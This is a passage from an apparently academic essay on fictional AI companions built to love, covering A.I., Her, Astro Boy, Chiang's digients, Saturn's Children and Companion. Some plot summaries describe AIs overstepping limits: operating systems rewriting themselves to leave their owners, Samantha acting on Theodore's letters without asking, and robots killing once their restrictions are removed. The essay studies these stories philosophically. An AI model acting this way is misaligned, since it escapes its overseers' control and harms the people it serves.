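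The robots have no physical sample of Monica until Teddy reminds David of the lock of her hair that David dropped when Henry shook him. The prank that helped turn Henry against David therefore allows David to see Monica again.

One of the robots comes to the house to explain the one-day limit. The robots could regrow a dead person's body from DNA, and they hoped to recover the person's memories too, because they had found that space-time seems to store information about every past event. The robot calls the experiment a failure because nobody they revived lived past the first day. Each person has a "pathway" through space-time that can be used only once.

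David says that perhaps the day will be like "that one day inside the amphibicopter" and last forever, which suggests that he remembers his two thousand years in the ice as a single day. The robot tells David that it only wants his happiness, and he answers that, in that case, it knows what it has to do.

### Monica's day

David finds Monica waking up in bed and whispers "I found you". He said the same thing when he walked in on her in the bathroom, and she screamed at him to get out. This time she says hi and thinks she must have dozed off. He offers her coffee the way she likes it, and she remarks that he never forgets how, so she remembers at least some of their time together before Martin came home. She is a little confused and asks what day it is, and he tells her it is today.

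It isn't clear how much else she remembers. The narrator says all her problems seem to have left her mind, and there is no Henry, no Martin and no grief, only David. The robots have warned him not to explain anything, because it would frighten her and spoil the day. He paints her pictures of his journey anyway, since he can't see the harm in it. When she tells him to make a wish over his birthday cake, he says it has already come true.

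At dusk David draws the shades without being asked. Monica says she ought to be tucking him in, but she can hardly keep her eyes open. She tells him twice that she loves him, and then that she has always loved him. The narrator says that she is more than asleep and that shaking her wouldn't wake her.

David has waited a very long time to hear this, but it is hard to know how far to trust her "always". If she remembers the forest, she is telling him that she loved him even as she drove away, which would fit with her tears, but if she doesn't, she is speaking only of the part of their life she remembers. Since she may have forgotten her husband and her son, her account of what she used to feel is unreliable, and her last words don't settle whether the original Monica loved David.

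### Who wrote the ending

Many viewers have blamed Spielberg for this reunion. Gizmodo's *How A.I. Artificial Intelligence Ends* describes a screening that a thunderstorm interrupted shortly before the last act; the writer later told friends that Kubrick's ghost had thrown the lightning. According to Inverse, people widely believe that Kubrick would have ended with David and Teddy trapped underwater forever. Spielberg responds that he felt obliged to go two thousand years into the future because Kubrick's treatment already did.

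Watson agrees with Spielberg. In the 2010 Eckleburg interview *Ian Watson*, he said that the last twenty minutes were "exactly what I wrote for Stanley and exactly what he wanted". He had made the same claim in 2002.

"Exactly" may be too strong. Melia reports in *The Post-Kubrickian* that the treatment Spielberg annotated has a softer ending than the film, in which David's love works a miracle and Monica stays with him for eternity. Ulivieri, however, lists her return for a single day among Watson's ideas that Kubrick kept. Kubrick went through many drafts and may have had both endings at different times. Watson's memory is also unreliable, as his mistake about the Flesh Fair showed. But in all of these accounts, Monica's return was planned before Spielberg began writing, and if Melia is right, the film's ending is harsher than the one Kubrick gave him.

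Brian Aldiss found the scene "overly sympathetic", according to SlashFilm's *Steven Spielberg's Divisive Ending For A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, but Watson considers it very bleak. In the 2002 interview, reprinted in *A Bundle of Interviews* (Watson, 2013), he describes David as alone for ever without his mother, in a universe with no life except the evolved robots.

SF Encyclopedia's *A.I* instead reads the ending as David and Monica dying together. It says that the robots' technology allows David only one day before his own dissolution, but in the film the one-day limit applies to Monica. The narration slightly supports Watson's reading, because it describes Monica as more than asleep but says only that David "went to sleep too". However, David told Monica on his first night in the house that he could never go to sleep, so something in him has changed, and he could be shutting down.

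### Whether Monica is really there

If the robot's explanation is true, the woman in the bed has Monica's body and some of her memories. The film supports this by emphasizing the lock of hair. A clone grown from it would know nothing about David's coffee, so the robots must also have recovered memories. The ban on second attempts suggests that she is more than a copy, because otherwise the robots could use the rest of the hair to make another Monica the next morning.

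Rosenbaum (2011), in *A Matter of Life and Death*, still calls the recreated Monica a simulacrum. He takes the robots for extraterrestrials, a mistake that Watson says quite a few American critics made, but his account of the day doesn't depend on it. In his view, the robots assemble the day from images in David's memory, and this Monica is the only one who can love him. That would explain why she is so like the mother he wanted, but not why Henry and Martin are missing, since David remembers both of them. Either the robots failed to recover the part of her mind concerned with them, or they left it out.

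The robots may instead have put the whole day into David's head and never recreated Monica. They have read his mind and already shown him one false figure, the Blue Fairy. Monica behaves as he would wish, and he falls asleep, which he isn't built to do. On this view, the robots have finished copying his memories and are giving him a pleasant last dream.

The illusion is the least convincing of these explanations, because the robots wouldn't need Teddy's lock of hair to produce a dream. They also wouldn't have to stop after one day, or upset David by telling him beforehand that they must. If they were willing to deceive him completely, they could have let him believe he had become a real boy, but the Blue Fairy refuses him that.

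Bright Lights Film Journal proposes that David's whole story is a fairy tale the future robots tell their young about a distant ancestor and the humans who made him. The film gives this some support. Ben Kingsley voices both the narrator and the robot who explains the one-day limit, and that robot speaks of humans with a reverence that makes most sense if they created its kind. The robots communicate by passing one another something like film, so they would tell a story as a film. The proposal also explains the least realistic events, such as the school of fish that carries David to the Blue Fairy and his ability to sleep at the end.

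The essay admits that the film offers little evidence of where these robots come from. Its proposal is about who is telling the story, so it is compatible with the other two explanations. Monica can still really come back within a fairy tale. But the proposal is a reason for caution, because if the robots are the storytellers, they may have portrayed their ancestors as kinder to David than they really were.

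### Whether the day makes up for what happened to David

How much the day does for David depends partly on what makes a life go well.

If only pleasure and suffering count, the day did David good, because the narrator says he thought it the happiest of his life. On that view, an illusion would have done him as much good as the real Monica. But it was only one day, after a great deal of fear and longing. If Watson is right and David wakes up the next morning, he may also be worse off in one respect than when he prayed to the statue, because he still had hope then and now knows that Monica can't come back.

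If what counts is whether David gets what he wants, the result is more mixed. He wished to be real, to be loved and to stay with Monica. He doesn't become real, though he wanted that mainly as a way to win her love. If the recreated woman is Monica, then Monica loves him, and he stays with her until dark. The day falls short of the one he described to Joe in Rouge City, since she tells him she loves him three times instead of a hundred, and he is the one who sees her to bed. He is satisfied, but if the robots planted the day in his mind, he is mistaken, because he wanted her love and not the impression of it.

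If knowledge, friendship and achievement are good for people in themselves, an illusion of Monica would give David almost none of what matters. If she is real, he has a loving companion and has completed an extraordinary search, although he can't be honest with her about where they are. He may even have learned something. The boy who clung to her in the forest would probably have tried to shake her awake, but now he agrees to the day knowing that it will end, and lies down beside her when it does.

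So if Monica is really there, the day is good for David on all three views, but that doesn't cancel the wrong Cybertronics did him. If a stranger replaces your stolen savings, the thief is still just as guilty, even though you are no longer poor. Cybertronics never apologises to David or repairs the harm, and the robots who comfort him had no part in making him.

Granting David's wish also leaves his imprinting unchanged. "Give him what he wants," one of the robots says, and none of them asks whether he might come to want anything else. This is understandable, since they had only just met him and he would have refused to have his love altered. But when Monica falls asleep, he loves her as much as ever, and the robots have used up the only way of bringing her back. They have cared for him as a hospice cares for a dying patient, by making him comfortable without treating the disease. This is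 kind if he never wakes, but if he does, he will have to live with that love for the rest of his existence.

### What nobody asks Monica

SF Encyclopedia objects that the robots never ask the recreated Monica whether she wants to spend her twenty-four hours as David's mother. It adds that she is the film's only important female character and that the film treats her mainly as a wife and mother, even after her death.

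She can't raise the matter herself, because she doesn't know that she has been dead for two thousand years, that everyone else she knew is dead too, or that she will die again that night. When she asks what day it is, David avoids the question. If she had known, she might have wanted to find out what became of Martin, to look at what was left of the world, or to be alone.

The robots could reply that she enjoyed herself, since she calls it a beautiful day, and that the truth would only have frightened her. They could also say that without David's wish she would have had no day at all. That argument was a poor excuse for the way Cybertronics designed David, and it is weaker here if she really is Monica. In that case, she had a life and preferences of her own long before the robots revived her, and they used her only return to grant someone else's wish, since nobody can come back twice.

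Monica is now in something like David's old position. Cybertronics made a robot child to meet a grieving woman's need, and she bound him to her with words that she told him wouldn't make sense. Two thousand years later, robots make a woman to meet the robot child's need, and tell him not to let her know what is happening. An essay in Bright Lights Film Journal points to the film's mirrors as a visual clue. Early on, David is reflected in several mirrors, as though he were waiting for Monica to make him real, and in the last scenes the multiple reflections are hers. The essay describes her as existing only as an audience for his needs.

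David's case is worse than Monica's. She is content and lives for one day, whereas his bond makes him miserable and he can never escape it. David is also much less to blame than Hobby. He is a small child who misses his mother, and the robots warned him to keep quiet. The robots are more responsible than he is, especially if they removed Henry and Martin from her mind on purpose. In that case her undivided attention to David would be as much a designed desire as his devotion to her.

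Asking Monica would have been risky for David because she might have said no. But he wanted her to choose him, and she could only have done that if she had known she had a choice.

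## Samantha in Her

In *Her*, a 2013 romantic drama that Spike Jonze wrote and directed, Samantha is an operating system with a woman's voice and no body. She falls in love with the man who bought her, comes to love hundreds of others as well, and then leaves. Anyone who thinks it was cruel to build David may feel that Cybertronics should have built something more like her.

### The plot

Theodore Twombly lives in Los Angeles in the near future and writes personal letters on other people's behalf. He and his wife Catherine have been apart for almost a year, but he hasn't signed the divorce papers. In a subway station he stops to watch an advertisement for the first artificially intelligent operating system. In the screenplay, *Her* (Jonze, 2011), a soothing voice calls the product a consciousness that listens to you, understands you and knows you.

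During installation, a computer voice asks Theodore whether he is social, whether he wants a male or female voice, and how he gets on with his mother. The voice cuts him off while he is explaining that his mother turns everything into a conversation about herself. Then a cheerful woman's voice says hello. When he asks whether she has a name, she reads a book of 180,000 baby names in two hundredths of a second and picks Samantha.

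Samantha sorts Theodore's email, proofreads his letters and talks him into a date, which goes badly. That night Samantha and Theodore have sex by talking, and the next morning she tells him he helped her discover that she can want things. When he meets Catherine to sign the divorce papers and mentions his new girlfriend, Catherine says he wanted a wife without having to deal with anything real. Samantha, who envies Catherine her body, finds a volunteer to stand in for her during sex, but Theodore can't go through with it. Afterwards he tells Samantha she isn't a person, and she hangs up on him. They make up the same night.

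Then Samantha starts changing fast. She stops wanting a body, and tells friends at a picnic that she is glad not to be stuck in one that will die. She gets to know a simulation of the philosopher Alan Watts, which other operating systems have built from his writings, and asks whether Theodore minds if she and Watts continue their conversation without words. One day Theodore can't reach her. He runs out of his office in a panic and falls in the plaza before she calls to explain that she was installing an upgrade. She and other systems wrote the upgrade, which lets them run without matter.

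Sitting on the subway steps, Theodore asks Samantha whether she is talking to "other people or OS's", and she says she is talking to 8,316. He asks how many others she is in love with, and she says 641. Some of the 8,316 may be operating systems, and perhaps some of the 641 are too. *This Endless Space between the Words* (Jollimore, 2015) gives the same two numbers for the finished film. Samantha says the other loves began in the last few weeks, that she can't stop it, and that it makes her love Theodore more. When he says she is either his or not his, she answers that she is both.

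Soon afterwards she tells him that all the operating systems are leaving. She compares their life together to a book she loves but now reads very slowly. The gaps between the words have become almost infinite, and she is living in those gaps. After she leaves, Theodore writes to Catherine to apologise. He takes his old friend Amy, whose operating system has also left, up to the roof, and they watch the sun rise.

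### Whether her makers designed her to love

Hobby announced that he would build a child who could love, but nobody in *Her* announces a similar aim. The installer tells Theodore that his answers will help create a system that fits his needs, and Samantha begins by asking how she can help. She tells him that the programmers' personalities are the basis of who she is, but that her ability to grow through experience makes her herself.

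Amy has befriended Ellie, an operating system her husband left behind when he moved out. At first she thought they had bonded so quickly because Ellie was programmed to bond with her. She changed her mind because a man she knows keeps flirting with his own system and getting turned down. A woman in her office is dating a system that belongs to somebody else, and Theodore has read that romances with operating systems are rare. The refusals are the best evidence that the systems' love isn't programmed, since a company that wanted its product to love the customer probably wouldn't let it reject him. The rarity of these romances is harder to reconcile with the 641 others Samantha says she loves, unless many of them are other systems or all the systems changed in the final weeks.

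Samantha's makers seem to have designed her to adapt, and adapting could lead to love. They can't have been very surprised that Theodore fell in love with her, since a lonely man whose mother never listened to him may well fall for a system that studies him and adapts to his needs. It is less obvious why Samantha should fall for him, and she worries about this herself. She is proud of having her own feelings, then hurt by the thought that they might be "just programming".

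David never wonders about this. Jagoe argues in *Depersonalized Intimacy* that humans are in the same position as machines, because ideology and other forces they can't see program them too. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks love is unreal if something outside the lover caused it. But nobody adjusts those forces to suit one paying customer, as the installer adjusts Samantha to suit Theodore.

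### How her love compares with David's

| Property | David's love for Monica | Samantha's love for Theodore |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | Nobody can remove it without destroying him | Nobody tries to remove it |
| Fixed on named persons | He loves only her as a mother | She loves 641 others as well |
| Unconditional | It survives being left in a forest | It survives his coldness, but she won't put up with everything |
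| Unending | It lasts as long as he does | She still loves him when she leaves, and nobody knows what happens next |
| Undeveloping | After two thousand years he wants the same things | Within months she wants different things |

Samantha is clearly David's opposite on only two of these, since she loves more than one person and her love changes. Her love may be permanent even though the relationship ends. As she leaves, she tells Theodore to come and find her if he ever gets to the same place, because nothing would pull them apart then.

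She doesn't control whom she loves, either. She didn't decide to love the 641, and she finds it as unsettling as Theodore does. After their quarrel, she asks herself why she loves him and concludes that she neither has nor needs an intellectual reason, which is close to Frankfurt's view. But she tells him that she will no longer try to be anything other than what she is and that she hopes he can accept it, whereas David, in the forest, offers to become whatever Monica wants.

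Samantha still loves Theodore when she leaves, but she can leave because she has other things to live for. She writes music, joins a physics book club and has friends whose conversation Theodore couldn't follow. David has one aim, and Gamez describes the imprinting as tragically committing him to it.

### Jollimore's doubts

Jollimore doubts that Samantha can love anyone. He thinks nobody can tell whether she is conscious, and that her saying she is doesn't settle it. A doll with a timer and a tape player inside will cry when you leave it alone, but it won't be suffering.

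Jollimore also doubts that there is one Samantha who lasts from day to day. Suppose two men seem to remember eating cake at a tenth birthday party, but one of them wasn't allowed any. Jollimore says that the other man's memory is real because his body ate the cake. Samantha has no body, and if different machines run her at different times, she may be more like a part that several actors play on different nights. The example shows that a real memory needs the right connection to the event, but a body may not be the only thing that can provide one. If Samantha's memory of the beach comes from what she recorded there, it seems to have the right connection.

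William James's account of emotion raises a further doubt about Samantha. He thought that feeling angry largely consists in feeling one's heart race and muscles tighten, and Samantha has neither a heart nor muscles. David at least has a body, so this worry and the previous one apply less to him. Bergen (2014), in *Moving "Past Matter"*, by contrast, thinks the film questions a nostalgic preference for bodies and presents Samantha's lack of one as a different kind of freedom.

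### Whether love survives such numbers

Jollimore argues that even if Samantha has feelings, she has too many lovers for any of the relationships to count as a romance. He draws on Robert Nozick, who thought that lovers form a "we", a shared identity that nobody can have with many people at once. If something wonderful happens to Theodore, it has to compete for Samantha's attention with whatever happened that day to her 641 other lovers. Theodore also knows almost nothing about most of her life, even though she has read all his email.

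Samantha answers that a heart isn't a box that fills up. Jollimore replies that lovers care about their share of someone's attention, not just the amount. A man who wants his partner to be faithful won't be reassured to hear that her sex drive is large enough for him and many others.

The amount of attention Theodore gets, at least, is probably not the problem. If a person would need five hours to read the book of names, Samantha read it 900,000 times as fast. If she divided that capacity equally among 8,317 conversations, including Theodore's, she could still read more than a hundred times as fast as a person in each. Theodore's share, however, would be about 0.012 per cent.

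A small share may not mean little love. A mother of four doesn't love each child a quarter as much as she would love an only child. Jollimore accepts this about children but says that romance is different, though some philosophers deny that romance has to be exclusive. Carrie Jenkins's *Modal Monogamy* (2015) argues against defining romantic love as monogamous. Santa Clara University's *But why Her?* cites Jollimore alongside Justin Clardy's defence of non-monogamy, and ends by suggesting that Theodore's choice may be understandable.

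People who defend open relationships usually insist that everyone involved should know about them, though, and Samantha kept hers secret for weeks. She says she was trying to work out how to tell Theodore. He has more reason to complain about the secrecy than about how many others she loves.

How much Theodore's troubles can affect Samantha does depend on how many people she loves. If each of her 642 lovers has one serious misfortune every ten years, she will hear about more than one a week. A human being would have to stop taking them all to heart. Perhaps Samantha wouldn't, but then her sympathy would be so unlike Theodore's that it is hard to know what it would be worth to him.

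### Whether love survives such growth

Jollimore thinks Theodore and Samantha were divided from the start, because he has a body that will die and she can never really understand what that is like. HuffPost's *The Difference of Life in Spike Jonze's 'Her'* similarly attributes her departure to how differently they experience time.

People love babies and dogs, so love doesn't require equal minds, but unequal growth endangers companionship. Theodore tells Samantha early on that the hard part of marriage is "growing without growing apart", which he had already failed to do with his human wife, Catherine. The Writers Guild of America's *101 Greatest Screenplays of the 21st Century* quotes Jonze as saying that the film was about people's fears of intimacy and their inability to connect, not about technology. But Theodore and Catherine could at least understand each other. By the time Samantha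 is talking to Watts without words, she could still love Theodore, but mostly as an adult loves a child, which is not the kind of love most men want from a girlfriend.

David does much better than Samantha by Jollimore's standards for devotion. He thinks about one person nearly all the time, and his happiness depends on her. Those qualities clearly aren't enough to make a relationship go well. Jollimore probably wouldn't recommend David's design either, since he ends by worrying that people will settle for a tame, risk-free imitation of love.

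### Whether her design is kinder

Samantha is better off than David, but in her film the AI leaves the human. The advertisement Theodore saw didn't mention that she could leave. When he can't reach her, he runs through the streets calling her name, much as David might have.

If all her lovers are human, Samantha leaves 642 people behind. If each grieves for a year, her departure causes 642 years of grief. By comparison, David would have grieved for 25 years if he had lasted 75 years and Monica had kept him for the first 50. Every other operating system leaves at the same time as Samantha, so Theodore's friends are losing someone too.

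Still, most people recover from heartbreak, which David can't do. Theodore has his friend Amy, and by the end he can write to Catherine without wanting anything from her. A Bright Lights Film Journal essay on *Her* argues that he can't live to his full potential while he and Samantha stay together, so he may be better off without her. A housebound customer with no such friend might not be. It is better to sell an adult a companion who might break his heart than to build a child who can never get over his mother, but the company should have told its customers about the risk.

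Cybertronics could have given David the same freedom to leave that Samantha has, and it would have hurt his buyers less than it hurt Theodore. Parents expect a child to grow up and leave home, and many would worry if he didn't, whereas Theodore was hoping for someone to share his life with.

### Whether anyone could sell her

The Boston Psychoanalytic Society and Institute's *An Off the Couch Discussion of the Film Her* (2014) points out that the film upsets audiences' expectation that a machine they have bought will do as they ask. Theodore is both Samantha's boyfriend and her owner, and he could be speaking as either when he protests, "But you're mine."

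A company could honestly sell an introduction to someone like Samantha, as a dating agency does, without promising that she would stay. But Samantha, unlike the agency's clients, hasn't signed up to meet people. The business would also be precarious, because her maker loses its entire product in one day. A competitor would soon offer a system that couldn't leave. Jollimore expects that a "more constrained and subservient version of Samantha" would find buyers. He quotes David Levy, who wrote *Love and Sex with Robots* (2007) and predicts that women leaving bad relationships will come to see robots as more dependable than a new man. Such a robot would be much like David, the robot boy in *A.I.* Unless a law protected a companion's freedom to leave, customers would probably pay to have it removed.

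### Whether she was free before she left

Samantha starts work as soon as she exists. She tidies Theodore's files without pay, and even while he is avoiding her, she sends his divorce papers to the lawyer. When his four-year-old goddaughter asks why she lives in a computer, she says she has no choice. Theodore is both the man she works for and her lover. *Love and Sex in the Age of Capitalist Realism* (Flisfeder and Burnham, 2017) treats the film's sexual relationship and its work relationship as running into parallel deadlocks.

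Samantha isn't simply Theodore's servant. She can hang up on him, and she sends his letters to a publisher without asking. Other systems refuse their owners' advances. She also gets the chance to explore other values and reject the ones she started with, which Schwitzgebel and Garza think such a being should have. So she is fairly free in love from early on. Her freedom to stop working is much less certain, because she never refuses to read his email, and Theodore could presumably have uninstalled her if she had.

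That changed only with the upgrade, which the systems wrote for themselves. Samantha's makers deserve some credit for building something that could grow, but there is no sign that they meant it to be able to leave. If they had foreseen the upgrade, they would have had strong commercial reasons to block it.

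## Robots made to love in other fiction

Samantha differs from David in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference saves her from ending up like him. She has no body, loves hundreds of others and helps to rewrite herself. Other writers have imagined robots more like David, but with one important part of his situation changed. These stories help to separate the parts of David's design that harm him from the parts that only look alarming. They can't show how a real robot would turn out, because an author can make a robot happy or miserable at will.

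### Astro Boy's second family

In Osamu Tezuka's Japanese comic *Astro Boy* (1952–1968), Dr Tenma, the head of the Ministry of Science, loses his son Tobio in a car accident and builds a robot in the boy's likeness. Hobby, who also lost a son, seems to have done the same with David. Tenma dotes on the robot until he notices that it never gets taller, then turns against it and sells it to a circus. Professor Ochanomizu, who later runs the ministry and campaigns for robots' rights, gets Astro Boy out of the circus and looks after him. Astro Boy later has a robot mother and father too.

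Tenma rejects his robot because it never changes, the same quality Hobby promotes in his sales pitch. Bright Lights Film Journal's essay on *A.I.* predicted that a parent would tire of a boy like that, and Tezuka had already drawn a parent who did. In an American comic-book version of the late 1980s, the scientist instead gets fed up within days because the robot is cold and doesn't behave like a child. In both versions, the man wanted his son back and blames the robot for not being him.

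At the circus, Astro Boy is about as badly off as David at the Flesh Fair. But he can accept Ochanomizu as a new guardian without an imprinting code, and he doesn't have to stop caring about Tenma first. David, by contrast, turns down the robot nanny who offers to look after him.

Like David, Astro Boy has a body that never grows, but he still makes friends, learns and finds work, most of it saving people. This suggests that David's permanently childlike body isn't what traps him. Tezuka did have a practical reason to let Astro Boy recover, because a hero who pined for his father in every instalment would have been hard to keep going for sixteen years.

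### An assistant who wants his first owner

*The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (Chiang, 2010) is about "digients", digital creatures that live in virtual worlds and learn from the people who raise them. Bryce Talbot trains one called Andro to be his personal assistant. Andro does the job so well that a software firm, VirlFriday, considers buying the rights to him and asks for demonstration copies.

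The copies are useless to anyone but Talbot. Andro will work for a new owner only if Talbot is there to give the orders. VirlFriday tries a filter that makes each new owner look and sound like Talbot, but it never fools a copy for more than a couple of hours. The copies keep looking for the original Talbot, and the executives eventually shut theirs down.

Nobody intended Andro to become attached to the man who trained him. The designers of his line of digients made them obsessive so that they would study for long periods without human company, and Andro's obsession settled on his trainer. Cybertronics went to great trouble to produce the same result because it was selling to parents, who want a child to love them and nobody else. VirlFriday wants an assistant that any customer can use, so it pays to remove the exclusive attachment. Neither firm is thinking about what would be good for the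 robot.

VirlFriday takes several years to produce an Andro who will work for anyone. It hires Talbot to restore earlier saved states of Andro and retrain them until one succeeds, then sells hundreds of thousands of copies. This doesn't help the Andros who missed Talbot, because the new Andro is a different one who never became so attached. Cybertronics might similarly destroy David and build a more adaptable boy.

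### A drug for loving a robot

At Hobby's presentation, a colleague asked how anyone could get a human being to love a robot back. In Chiang's story, a company called Polytope addresses this problem with drugs. It wants to breed obsessive digients like Andro and believes they will turn out better if their trainers feel affection for them, but the digients are so charmless that nobody does. Polytope therefore requires its trainers to wear InstantRapport, a skin patch that releases a mixture of oxytocin and opioids whenever the wearer is with a particular individual. People already use the patch to repair marriages and strained relationships with their children.

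Polytope offers a job to Ana Alvarado, a former zookeeper who has raised a digient called Jax for years. It comes with a high salary, three years' guaranteed employment and a large signing bonus, but also a drug patch that would make her love strangers. She finds the patch insulting, because a professional can train an animal without being in love with it. But the virtual world where Jax lived has closed, and he now lives in a private copy with almost nobody in it. Rewriting his software for the replacement world would cost far more than Ana and the other owners can afford. Because she loves Jax, she is considering the patch, hoping that once inside Polytope she can persuade the company to pay for the rewrite.

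If Cybertronics had sold Monica a patch like Chiang's along with the code, it would have bound her as well as David, at least while she wore it. Unlike him, she was an adult who could read the terms and refuse. If an attachment with a strange origin can still be love, David would have got what he wanted. But the patch wouldn't have made him any safer for Martin to live with, and a mother drugged into keeping both boys might have been slower to see the danger. Still, if a company insists on engineering a bond between an adult and a child, it seems better to start with the adult.

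### Whether Marco can consent

Binary Desire, a maker of sex dolls, makes the owners another offer. It will pay for the rewriting in return for the right to sell copies of their digients as sexual partners. Its representative, Jennifer Chase, describes at least two years of training. The digients would get suitable bodies and experiment with one another, and then the company would bond each of them to a compatible customer by strengthening the emotional side of their time together. She says the digient will find this "indistinguishable from falling in love spontaneously". The contract forbids non-consensual sex and keeps the safeguards that protect the digients from torture.

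Ana objects to the coercion, because the digients would have no choice about what they enjoy. Chase answers that humans don't choose either. As a little girl, Chase had no interest in kissing boys, and if it had been up to her, that would never have changed. She adds that some people's desires make them miserable for life, while each digient will have a partner who suits it perfectly. When Ana protests that this wouldn't be real, Chase points out that Ana thinks Jax's affection for her is real, although a company designed him too.

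Chase is right that a desire can be real even if someone else caused it. Ana has a better objection in her later message to the other owners, where she argues that a relationship needs some give and take. Binary Desire admits that it won't get a bond right the first time, so it will keep restoring the digient to an earlier state and adjusting him until he loves the customer, who never has to accommodate him.

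The digient's own response would count for little if the technicians could keep restoring him and trying again, since he wouldn't remember any of his refusals. If he had one chance in ten of falling in love with a certain customer on each attempt, the probability that he would have fallen for her would be 88 per cent by the twentieth attempt and over 99 per cent by the fiftieth.

So far nobody has asked the digients. When Derek Brooks, another owner, tells his digient Marco about the offer, Marco is in favour of it. His argument goes roughly like this:

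1. Everything he likes now, he likes because Blue Gamma, the company that made him, made him like it.
2. Blue Gamma did nothing wrong.
3. Binary Desire would be doing much the same thing, but with his agreement.
4. So Binary Desire wouldn't be doing anything wrong either.

Derek attacks the third step. Blue Gamma made Marco like food, but left him to find out which foods he liked best. Marco says that isn't very different, but it is the difference between a David who can love and a David who must love Monica. Someone who likes food in general can eat something else when his favourite runs out. Marco could reply that he accepts the risk, but he is still agreeing to more than Blue Gamma ever did to him.

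Marco also gives a reason to doubt his own case. Derek worries that Marco might want to alter his own reward system, and Marco says he doesn't, because he "might make mistake that stop self from fixing mistake". Marco thinks it would be safe to let Binary Desire do it, and Derek agrees. They accept this too easily. The company's engineers are less likely than Marco to damage him by accident, but a successful alteration would also stop him from wanting to undo it. He would love the customer even if she turned out to be selfish, so his contentment would be no better evidence than David's that he had been treated well.

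Ana and Derek then discuss what it would take to respect a digient's decision as they would an adult's. Derek points out that if a grown woman wants to wear the patch, they have no grounds to stop her. Ana replies that Jax lacks experience. He has never had a job or a romance, and accepting would mean having both, perhaps forever. Once he had tried them, she couldn't really object. This is a sensible test, and it doesn't assume that digients are stupid or that sex is bad for them.

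Derek later sees a problem with this, because the digients can't get the experience that would make them ready to decide while they live in an empty world, and getting them out will take money. He also wonders whether he is holding Marco to a human standard of maturity that doesn't suit him. Perhaps Marco understands what he is better than Derek does. Marco had already complained that if being ready to decide meant agreeing with Derek, he would never be ready.

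This part of the argument is hard to settle. A guardian who always finds his ward too immature to disagree with him isn't protecting the ward's freedom. But years earlier, after a quarrel, Marco and his brother Polo asked Derek to restore them both to the week before so they could forget it. Derek refused, and told them they would have to forgive each other or live with it. Now he is considering letting a company restore Marco again and again until Marco loves a stranger.

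Copying complicates things further. Marco proposes that one copy of him stay and become independent while another goes to work for Binary Desire. The Marco who agrees will therefore stay at home with Derek, and somebody else will wake up in love. Marco doesn't mind, since Polo began as a copy of him. But Polo has become a separate person, and their big quarrel was over whether it was fair that Marco had come first. In Marco's defence, the new copy would start with all his memories, including the memory of agreeing, so at that moment it would presumably give the same answer. In that respect it is like anyone who wakes up to find yesterday's decision has taken effect.

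Derek signs. He tells Marco not to do it just to help the others, but his own reasons have little to do with Marco. He is in love with Ana, and she won't need to wear the patch if Binary Desire pays for the rewriting. He asks himself whether it is better to alter Marco's mind than Ana's, and decides to protect Ana's because he values her more. Ana doesn't know this and is appalled.

Marco might have been competent to consent, but he needed a guardian with no stake in the answer to judge that, and his guardian, Derek, had one. David had even less protection, because nobody asked him and the woman who decided for him was the one he would love.

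### Freya and the missing humans

Freya, the heroine of Charles Stross's novel *Saturn's Children* (2008), is a robot courtesan built to adore human beings. According to Boing Boing (2008), humanity died out before anyone switched her on. By the time of the story, humans have been gone for two hundred years, according to the novel's publisher, Penguin Random House (2008). Robots have built their own society across the solar system, with the rich at the top and the enslaved at the bottom, and Freya takes a job carrying a package from Mercury to Mars.

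Freya is attached to humans as a class, which makes her more like one of Lorenz's goslings than David is. Her design looks much safer than his, because a robot like her could have been just as happy with the people next door if Monica had died. But the design only makes it less likely that she will lose everyone she could love, and Stross imagines human extinction, which brings that loss to every robot of her kind at once. Gigolo Joe would have been in the same position if the police hadn't taken him away and he had lasted as long as David.

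Freya has never met a human, so she hasn't lost anyone as David loses Monica, but he at least had a mother and can remember her. His love takes up his whole life, while hers leaves room for a career and plenty of adventure. People could always dirty some clothes to give Petersen's laundry robot work, but no humans are left for Freya to love. Whoever switched her on must share the blame with her designers, since it was already too late for her to have what she wanted.

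Gizmodo reports that many of her near-identical sisters have killed themselves, bereft of their "one true love", while others have found a purpose in a conspiracy to recreate human beings. Robots with the same designed desire can evidently live very different lives, depending on what else they find to care about. The conspirators' plan resembles what the future robots do with Monica's hair, and has the same fault, because it would create a person to meet somebody else's need. It would also be riskier because these robots can't help obeying humans. A single new human, or anyone who controlled that human, could have enormous power over them.

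Stross's robots know what their makers did to them, and Fantasy Literature notes that their conditioning keeps them from feeling truly free. David never wishes that he didn't love Monica, but Freya, one of Stross's robots, may well wish that she weren't built to adore humans. This makes her less content than David is on his good days, though she can at least see that something has been done to her.

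### What happens to Patrick

In Drew Hancock's film *Companion* (2025), Josh rents a robot girlfriend, Iris, from a company called Empathix. He sets what the film calls a love link, which makes her devoted to him. Unlike Monica, he can also adjust his robot afterwards, using an app on his phone, and he keeps Iris's intelligence at 40 per cent. Iris doesn't know that she is a robot. She has also been given a false past with Josh, as David never was with Monica, and fondly remembers a meeting that never happened. If love means valuing a shared history, as Kolodny thinks, part of what Iris values is a fiction.

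Josh and his friend Kat want to steal $12 million from Kat's boyfriend, Sergey. Josh removes the restriction that stops Iris from hurting people. When Sergey assaults her by a lake, she kills him, as Josh and Kat had hoped. She escapes with Josh's phone and raises her intelligence to 100 per cent.

Another guest, Patrick, is also a companion robot and belongs to a man called Eli. Patrick tells Eli that he has worked out he is a robot and loves him anyway. Soon afterwards Iris shoots Eli dead in a struggle.

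Patrick is now in the position David would have been in if Monica had died, except that somebody can move his love to a new person. This should be a mercy, but Josh moves it to himself, makes Patrick more aggressive, removes his restrictions too and sends him after Iris. Patrick, who was grieving minutes earlier, kills a police officer, then Kat, and then one of the two Empathix workers who come to collect Iris. He is about to kill the other when Iris reminds him of Eli. His memories come back, and he kills himself with a cattle prod.

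Patrick's first attachment returns, much as a chick's preference for its first object can return after a second has replaced it. Josh changed whom Patrick served but left his memories intact. A more thorough reassignment might have erased Eli and spared Patrick the grief. But then Patrick would have gone on killing for Josh and never known that he had loved anyone else.

Transferring a robot's love isn't necessarily wrong. If Eli's sister had taken Patrick in and given him time, he might have had a decent life. He needed someone to use the power for his sake, but the film's design gives it to whoever is holding the phone. A code to cancel David's love would have had the same problem, whether Monica or Cybertronics held it. But cancelling would at least have left David with nobody to obey, whereas transferring Patrick's love gives Josh a devoted accomplice.

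Iris escapes because the surviving Empathix worker frees her from the app. She then goes back to the house and kills Josh. Raising her intelligence to 100 per cent hadn't been enough to free her, because Josh could still turn it down to nothing once he had caught her.

### A companion who comes to want something else

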